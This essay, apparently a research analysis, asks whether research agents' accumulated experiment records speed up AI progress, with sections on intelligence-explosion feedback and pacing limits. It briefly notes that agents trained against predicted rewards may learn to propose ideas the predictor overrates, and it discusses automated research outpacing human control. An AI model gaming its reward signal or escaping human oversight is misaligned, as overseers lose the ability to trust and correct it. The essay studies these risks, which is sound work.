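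Later tests showed less transfer between models. According to *SKILL.PNG* (2026), a SkillOpt page written for one small model raised the scores of three others by 2 to 6 points on one benchmark and made no significant difference on the other benchmarks. In *SkillAdam* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini reached 76% of GPT-5.5's score when it used the larger model's SkillOpt pages, but that share includes whatever it could do without them.

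Newer models may also gain less from such pages. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) applied SkillOpt to GPT-6 Luna on command-line tasks, and the system returned its starting page unchanged. But it checked each edit on only nine tasks, so it could easily have missed a small improvement.

### When a memory does harm

A lesson can lose its value as the harness merges it with others. In one of Tam and colleagues' competitions, an agent recorded exactly which expression in its code lacked a closing bracket. After three merges, only general advice about balancing brackets remained. The same error returned at attempt 79. At attempt 80, the agent consulted the merged lesson, left the faulty expression unchanged and failed again.

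An agent can also apply a correct lesson too broadly. In Qin and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 missed the deadline on the first task of a series because it started a long test before saving any solution. It then wrote itself a rule to produce a valid solution within about three minutes. On a later task, it quickly trained a simple model on part of the data and made only two valid attempts. The copy without memory made eight and reached an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.978 for the agent with memory. Other work on the same machine also affected this series, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

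Relevant memories can narrow an agent's search. On one forecasting task, Sonnet received cards that closely matched the new data and named a best method. It had a working model in 9 minutes instead of 21, but its final error was higher, at 0.588 compared with 0.543 with unrelated cards and 0.538 with no cards.

Storing failures can make an agent perform worse. When Wei and colleagues stored failed attempts along with successful ones, a simple system that looks up similar cases went from completing 59% of household chores to 25%. A system that edits and prunes its own memory fell only from 66% to 57%. Both systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a stronger model might be better at ignoring bad examples. Recording failures can still help, as it clearly did for Meta's agents, but each failed attempt needs a clear label and a cause, or an agent may copy it.

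Untested instructions can be worse than none. In the SkillOpt study, GPT-5.4 scored 50.0% on questions about documents without instructions, 20.4% with instructions that a model wrote in one go, and 62.8% with SkillOpt's own page of instructions, which had to pass a test after every edit. A research team could test its playbook the same way, but only the lessons that it can check quickly, because testing a lesson about a three-day training run takes at least three days.

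### Predicting results from past experiments

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that records can improve research judgement. The researchers collected 2,653 experiments from nine projects, including several that trained small language models. A language model read some of the records, then predicted how well other changes would work before seeing their results.

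Records from the same project made the predictions much better. The average *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the model puts all the changes in the right order and about 0 if it guesses, rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them. In a separate test on five projects, records from other projects raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

Better predictions led to better choices. In each of eight rounds, the model picked three experiments from 16 new proposals. The best improvement it found was 15.8% larger with 244 records from the same project than with no records, and 11.6% larger with 244 records from other projects. In the replay of Kuaishou's experiments, by contrast, summaries of earlier work did not consistently help a language model choose. This may be because Wang and colleagues supplied hundreds of full records, all measured against a fixed baseline.

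Having records also helped more than using a stronger model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on one project, and the weakest with records scored slightly higher (0.64) than the best without them (0.62). That best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.90 with records, so even a strong model evidently lacks knowledge that only past experiments can supply.

The tests measure a narrow kind of judgement, however, because the model chose among proposals rather than inventing them. The evidence for transfer between projects comes only from models of 100 to 190 million parameters. Records from other projects can also mislead. Several projects had improved after adopting Muon, a training method, so a simple statistical predictor predicted that a variant of Muon would improve nanochat. But nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5, without any records, predicted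 almost exactly how much worse.

### Training a model on research logs

A team could train a model on its records instead of giving it the records to read, so that the knowledge would take up no space in the context window. Wang and colleagues only gave the model records to read, and they propose training as the next step.

Related work already trains agents on the results of experiments, as *MLExpert* did with data-science competitions. Real experiments are slow, so *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) and *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) use another model's predictions of the outcomes as rewards. This lets an agent learn from many more attempts, but it may also learn to propose ideas that the predictor overrates. This work aims to improve general research skill, which is different from knowing the history of one team's model.

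A serious drawback of training a model on that history is that removing a wrong or outdated belief from its weights takes further training, whereas an agent can correct a playbook by deleting a line. After a change of baseline like Meta's, a model trained on the old records would keep recommending the old settings until someone retrained it. Training therefore seems better suited to lasting patterns, such as which kinds of change tend to work on larger models, while written records seem better suited to facts that change with the software.

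### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the same research agents with and without months of their own records. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period than most. Its agents supervised a training run for 14.7 days, kept shared records throughout and recovered from 11 failures. But the study compares them with a fixed training recipe and a general-purpose agent, so it cannot show how much the records contributed.

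A company that has run research agents for at least six months could fill the gap. It would freeze the record and collect 16 problems that arose afterwards, preferably on private models that no language model has read about. Three groups of agents would then work on every problem, with the same language model, tools and computing power:

- one with the team's own record
- one with a record of the same size from an unrelated project
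- one with an empty record, equivalent to the fast beginner

For half of the problems, the company would first switch to a new baseline so that part of the record would be out of date. Engineers who don't know which group produced a result would repeat the best runs and test them at full size. They would also rate the questions each group chose to study.

Repairs per experiment and the time to a first valid result would measure operational knowledge. The size of the final improvement and the engineers' ratings would measure research judgement. If the record contains only operational knowledge, the group that has it should start faster and the others should catch up, as in Qin and colleagues' half-hour tasks. If it also improves judgement, the lead should last or grow. If the unrelated record helps just as much, the team's own experience was not the cause of the gain. If the record makes results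 worse on the problems with a new baseline, the harm from outdated entries outweighs the benefit of the useful ones.

The experiment would be expensive but possible. If each run took a week on eight GPUs, 16 runs in each of three groups would use 64,512 GPU-hours, less than two-fifths of what Wang and colleagues' experiments used. With 16 runs per group, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the usual spread between runs. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many runs.

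A version that needs fewer resources would hide the record from a random selection of new projects and compare their progress with that of the rest. It would also show whether anyone misses the record when it is gone, which is one of the four tests of standard infrastructure.

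## What accumulated knowledge would do to the pace of AI progress

If months of records do make research agents better, how much this would speed up AI progress depends on the kind of knowledge in the records. Operational knowledge removes waste, so it can't speed up research any further once the waste is gone. Research judgement makes each experiment more useful, and agents might keep improving their judgement for much longer.

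### Fewer failures and better choices

At Amazon, 18% of the experiments on book embeddings failed for technical reasons. If a playbook prevented every such failure, the same GPUs would produce 100 useful runs instead of 82:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 1.22

Even a perfect playbook could raise the number of useful runs to at most 1.22 times the old number. The actual gain would be smaller if most failed jobs crash within a minute, and larger if faulty jobs occupy GPUs for longer than healthy ones.

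Better judgement about which experiments to run could help more. Karpathy's agent kept about 20 of the 700 changes it tried, or 3%. An agent that chose its experiments well enough to keep 6% would find improvements twice as fast on the same hardware, and most of its experiments would still fail.

In an invented example, one team prevents all its technical failures at once and works at 1.22 times its old pace from then on. Another raises its success rate by a tenth every month. The second team matches the first after two months, and after a year it works at 3.1 times its old pace, with a success rate of just over 9%.

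Nobody has observed steady growth like the second team's. In Wang and colleagues' prediction study, records from the same project made the best improvement 15.8% larger, less than the 22% that Amazon could gain by preventing failures. The case for a large effect from judgement therefore depends on the gain repeating, which no study has tested. Agents may need better judgement just to maintain their pace, because they find the easy improvements first.

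### What happens when people leave the cycle

Agents also save time by doing work that people used to do between runs. *Amdahl's law*, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for parallel computers, gives the limit on this kind of gain:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Here p is the share of time spent on the part being improved, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. For example, in a research cycle with five days of training and two days of human work, p is 2/7 for the human part.

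| Change | Length of cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Human work takes half as long | 6 days | 1.17 |
| Human work takes a tenth as long | 5.2 days | 1.35 |
| No human work | 5 days | 1.40 |
| Training takes half as long, human work unchanged | 4.5 days | 1.56 |

An agent that did all the human work instantly would make the cycle only 1.4 times as fast. Halving the training time would speed it up more. If 18% of the runs had been failing and the agent also prevented those failures, the team would get useful results 1.7 times as fast.

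When training runs are short, a person's time can take up most of the cycle. If a person needed 25 minutes to think of a change and read the result of a five-minute run, removing the person would make the cycle six times as fast. This is one reason demonstrations on small models look much more impressive than the same methods would on a model that trains for a week.

These figures apply to a single chain of experiments, where each starts after the previous one finishes. A team can also run several at once. If one researcher spends two days on each experiment and prepares new ones while others are training, the researcher can handle 3.5 experiments a week. Each *training slot*, a set of GPUs that runs one job at a time, can complete 1.4 a week.

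| Training slots | Experiments a week with one researcher | Experiments a week with agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | None |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7 | 2 times |
| 20 | 3.5 | 28 | 8 times |

The agents add no experiments when there is one slot, because the GPUs were already busy all week, but they raise the number eightfold when there are 20. A company that owned 20 slots would normally have hired enough researchers to use them, since idle GPUs are expensive, so a well-run lab is probably closer to the first row than to the last.

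Running experiments in parallel doesn't speed up a series of steps that each need the result of the previous one. A team can take 52 such steps a year with a seven-day cycle and 73 with a five-day cycle, however many GPUs it has. Once the GPUs are fully used, agents can speed up research only by choosing better experiments or by reducing the compute each one needs, for example by stopping hopeless runs early.

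### How far labour can replace compute

The same question arises for a whole lab, or for the whole industry. If agents supply a hundred times as much research labour but the number of GPUs stays the same, how much faster does research go? Economists describe such trade-offs with a *production function* that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

E = (α·L^ρ + (1 − α)·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

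E is the total research effort, L is research labour by people and agents, C is the computing power for experiments, and α is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. The elasticity σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort, however much labour is added. If σ is 1, the formula becomes L^α·C^(1−α), and adding labour can raise research effort without limit.

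The table starts with L and C both at 1, gives them equal weight (α = ½) and then increases labour alone.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

The rows are fairly close together at ten times the labour but very far apart at a hundred times and beyond, which is the range that matters if AI takes over research completely. It is therefore hard to tell from data on the present stage of automation what would happen later.

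Research judgement makes each experiment more valuable, which has the same effect as adding GPUs. If accumulated knowledge doubled the value of every experiment, C would in effect double, and the two ceilings would rise from 2 and 4 to 4 and 8. Adding more agents of the same quality can only bring a lab closer to its existing ceiling.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic provides some evidence on this. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses its implications. Davidson works at Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI. Progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast, even though growth in its training compute had not sped up. METR's guess was that AI had caused most of the change.

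This counts against the most pessimistic view, on which extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. As Davidson says, it doesn't test the milder view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. A twofold speed-up is compatible with the last two rows of the table. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

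### When software progress feeds on itself

AI progress could accelerate even without more hardware if better software produced better research agents, which then produced better software. Whether this feedback would gather speed or die out depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual way of estimating this:

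r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of GPUs. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same GPUs supply twice as much research labour, but the next doubling also takes more work than the last. In the simplest models, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

- If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about four and the third takes three.
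- If r is 1, every doubling takes six months.
- If r is 0.5, the second doubling takes a year and the third takes two years.

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Forethought calls the accelerating case a *software intelligence explosion*.

That threshold assumes that research effort rises in step with labour. If compute is a bottleneck, the condition is harder to meet:

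r × s > 1

Here s is the percentage by which effort rises when labour rises by 1%. In the middle row of the table of elasticities, s starts at 0.5, so r has to be above 2. After labour has grown tenfold, s is 0.24, and r has to be above 4.2. If the elasticity is below 1, s keeps falling as labour grows, so the acceleration eventually stops unless compute grows too. More efficient algorithms partly offset this by letting the same GPUs run more experiments of a given quality.

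Davidson divides the feedback into three steps and revises his view of each after METR's assessment. The measure of capability is either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, or Anthropic's version of it.

| Step in the feedback | Davidson's revised view | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models supply more research labour | Much stronger than he thought | Labour grew a lot while ECI rose by only about two years' worth of progress |
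| More labour increases total research effort | Slightly stronger | Progress sped up without faster growth in compute, but bottlenecks may appear later |
| More effort makes models more capable | A bit stronger | Research inputs seem to have bought more progress than he had assumed |

He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way". He thinks the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident than he is that one will happen. Accumulated research judgement would let a fixed stock of GPUs produce more, which would strengthen the second step, where his evidence is weakest.

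A serious objection to high estimates of r is that some algorithms work well only in large training runs. Davidson attributes this argument to several writers, including some at Epoch AI. He gives a made-up example using mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ calculations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A lab that discovers the method and then buys far more compute will record the larger gain. During an intelligence explosion, compute would hardly grow, so the lab would get a gain closer to the smaller one.

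Davidson replies that labs probably measure their algorithms every few months, so compute grows little between measurements. He illustrates the correction with another invented example, in which a lab's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and performs as well as a model that would have needed 10²⁶ with the 2025 methods, an apparent gain of 3.3 times. At the 2025 scale, the new methods might give a gain of only 2.5 times.

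Davidson considers the bias small. But r is a ratio of growth rates, so gains are compared by their logarithms, and a 2.5-fold gain is only about three-quarters of a 3.3-fold gain. A correction of that size would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9 and reverse the prediction. Only the labs have the data, and Davidson asks them to publish tests of new algorithms at the older scale.

Algorithms that need large scale to work also complicate the experiment record. An agent that tried mixture of experts on a small model could reasonably record it as a dead end. The record would have to include model size, and someone would have to pay for larger runs to learn which failed methods are worth retrying. This part of research judgement is expensive to acquire, however many agents are available.

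### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

If agents were already making AI research much more productive, measures of progress should show it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published one of the most direct measures, the *pretraining loss* of OpenAI's models. It tracks how well a model predicts text before any further training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity:

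log-perplexity = −(sum of ln p over all tokens) ÷ (number of tokens)

As with Karpathy's bits per byte, p is the probability of the correct token and lower scores are better, but OpenAI uses natural logarithms and divides by tokens instead of bytes.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses data on 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and at a rate of about 17% a year afterwards.

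Accumulated knowledge among research agents could produce such a break, but so could several other things. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, a problem it fixed with a model code-named Spud in about March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research bearing fruit at once. In gw's view, OpenAI could then quickly train several larger models with computing power it had previously been unable to use. gw is not certain of this explanation but considers it the one that others have to beat.

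The older data points fit this account. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. So part of the recent fall in loss brought OpenAI's regular models to a level GPT-4.5 had already reached.

The sevenfold figure also compares a brief fast period with a long slow one. The total fall since 2022 averages between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate. That twofold figure is more relevant if the improvements merely arrived late, but it is too low if OpenAI has found a faster pace that it can keep up.

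OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Such a chart could separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods, and research agents would contribute mainly to the methods. Under scaling laws, each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the runs would have to be very much larger to explain the whole break.

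Measurement problems could also distort the trend. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. That would affect the older part of the curve more than the break in 2026. The held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The sample is also all code, so a model trained on a larger share of code could score better without being better at predicting other text.

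The timing is the best reason to doubt that agents started the acceleration. It began in February 2026, and work on the models released around then must have begun months earlier. Median use of coding agents in OpenAI's research department was about 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. Agents may well have contributed to the models of late 2026, by which time they ran for more hours than OpenAI's researchers worked.

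### Whether other measures agree

Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training. GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model, had roughly equal pretraining losses, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, largely because of reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A lab can therefore make great progress without lowering its pretraining loss, as OpenAI did between 2023 and 2025.

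The reverse may have happened in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss shows a break that does not appear in two capability indexes, ECI and MCI. To explain the difference, three METR researchers suggest that models vary in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. METR offers this as a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

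Capability scores had already begun rising faster, for a reason unrelated to research agents. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The best explanation was that the trend changed with the first reasoning models in 2024, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. On the fourth, which showed no acceleration, models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

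Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, possibly because the company started large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. If AI-assisted research had caused a second speed-up on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original rate. Instead, each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two.

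Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He has access to internal data that outsiders don't, and METR, which examined some of it, also thought AI was the main cause. But he dates the acceleration some months later than the break in Anthropic's public scores, so the two sides may partly be explaining different events.

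To tell these explanations apart, a lab could train the same small model every few months, with a fixed amount of compute, using its latest methods. If the gains between tests got larger as agents did more of the research, while the number of researchers and GPUs stayed level, agents would be the most likely cause. The lab would still need to compare agents with and without access to their records to learn how much of the gain came from accumulated knowledge.

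### Private records and the lead of large labs

The largest labs run the most experiments, so they will have the longest records. For operational knowledge, that is a limited advantage. If labour per experiment fell by 20% with each doubling of experience, as labour per plane did in early aircraft factories, a lab with ten times as much experience as a rival would need about half as much labour per experiment.

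A rival can also learn from other people's records. In Wang and colleagues' tests, records from other projects gave almost three-quarters as much improvement as records from the same project. If that holds for larger models, a shared public archive of experiments, including the failures, would let small teams learn much of what the large labs know. Written records are easier to copy than the skill the Glasgow physicists had to learn in Moscow, and researchers who change employers take some knowledge with them.

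Knowledge about scale will probably stay more concentrated. Only a lab that trains very large models can record which small-model results hold up in them, and a competitor would have to spend a similar amount to find out for itself. A large lab can also pay to retest failed ideas on each new baseline, so its record of what doesn't work will stay more accurate.

Knowledge about data may be the most valuable kind. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and the newer model designs and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used at most 10¹⁹ calculations per model and judged the results with fairly easy benchmarks, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

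Anyone could use the datasets in that study. But a frontier lab that keeps private its data recipes and the results of thousands of attempts to improve them has an advantage that competitors can't get by reading its papers on model design. The finding also suggests that autonomous research loops that can change only the training code, as in Karpathy's public project, leave out the larger source of progress.

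Labs regard even summary data as sensitive. Pachocki writes that publishing the loss figures "took some consideration" because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. A full record of experiments would reveal much more.

### How speed affects old lessons

Faster research also makes stored lessons out of date sooner, which could limit the advantage of a long record. In the earlier example, a team that keeps 96% of its experience each month and runs 10 experiments a month has a useful stock that levels off at 250 experiments' worth. If the pace of change quadruples, so that one new month brings as much change as four old ones, and the team still runs 10 experiments a month, the stock levels off at about 66.

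| Situation | Experience kept each month | Useful stock of experience | Labour per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 96% | 250 experiments | 1.7 hours |
| Change and experiments both four times as fast | 85% | 265 experiments | 1.7 hours |
| Change four times as fast, same number of experiments | 85% | 66 experiments | 2.6 hours |

If the team also runs experiments four times as fast, it replaces old lessons as quickly as it loses them. A team is at risk when its software and models change faster than its agents can experiment. A small company that depends on another lab's models and tools could be in that position, because each new release may invalidate some of its lessons.

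After their baseline changed, Meta's agents needed five experiments to relearn how to run jobs smoothly. At that rate, they would spend a quarter of their time relearning if a new baseline arrived every 20 experiments, and all of it if one arrived every five. More frequent breakthroughs would therefore make general lessons, such as how to check a surprising result, more useful relative to detailed lists of settings.

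### Attempts to slow the feedback

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible to slow the feedback down. They wrote that automated research might speed up AI progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results.

Anthropic has since begun a small experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that aims to make future models more capable. This is the main voluntary commitment in Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

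Research can continue during the wait because the company still has its previous model, but a fixed wait slows progress more when progress is fast. If AI made research twice as fast every six months, agents that were always 14 days behind would work about 5% more slowly, and agents 60 days behind about 20% more slowly. If the doubling time shrank to 60 days, those figures would rise to about 15% and 50%.

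The AI Futures Project has a detailed forecasting model of this process. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used it to estimate the delay to two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's latest published model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
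|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

The agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence, since both depend on the same forecasting model. Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. His estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is stricter than covering only major releases.

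*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic separately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This longer delay appears to achieve much less, because research continues in the meantime and the delayed run can start with better methods. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

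Critics think these delays are far too short. In his September essay, Amodei himself said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. Gould and Bostock conclude the proposed waiting periods would not add that much time. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

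A waiting period also doesn't slow the growth of the experiment record. For 14 days the older model can run experiments, update playbooks and list dead ends, and on the fifteenth day the new model can read all of it. If accumulated knowledge matters more than the strength of the newest model, as it did in Wang and colleagues' comparison of 13 models on one project, the wait will slow research less than model strength alone would suggest.

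OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed a different kind of limit, in which companies would agree not to train beyond certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At that level, the model's typical probability for the correct token in OpenAI's sample would be about one half.

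Such a number would not be comparable across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the score. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens, as Karpathy does, would remove that difference, but companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, since it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Lorica explains that labs that had reached the limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. They could also use the time to find better ways to train. Their agents would keep collecting results, and the first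 model after the limit was lifted could be a much larger step than usual.

Lifland sees more promise in capping the compute companies use for AI research and development. A cap would directly reduce the number of experiments, so it would also slow the growth of the record. It would have less effect on agents with excellent judgement, because they could learn more from each experiment.
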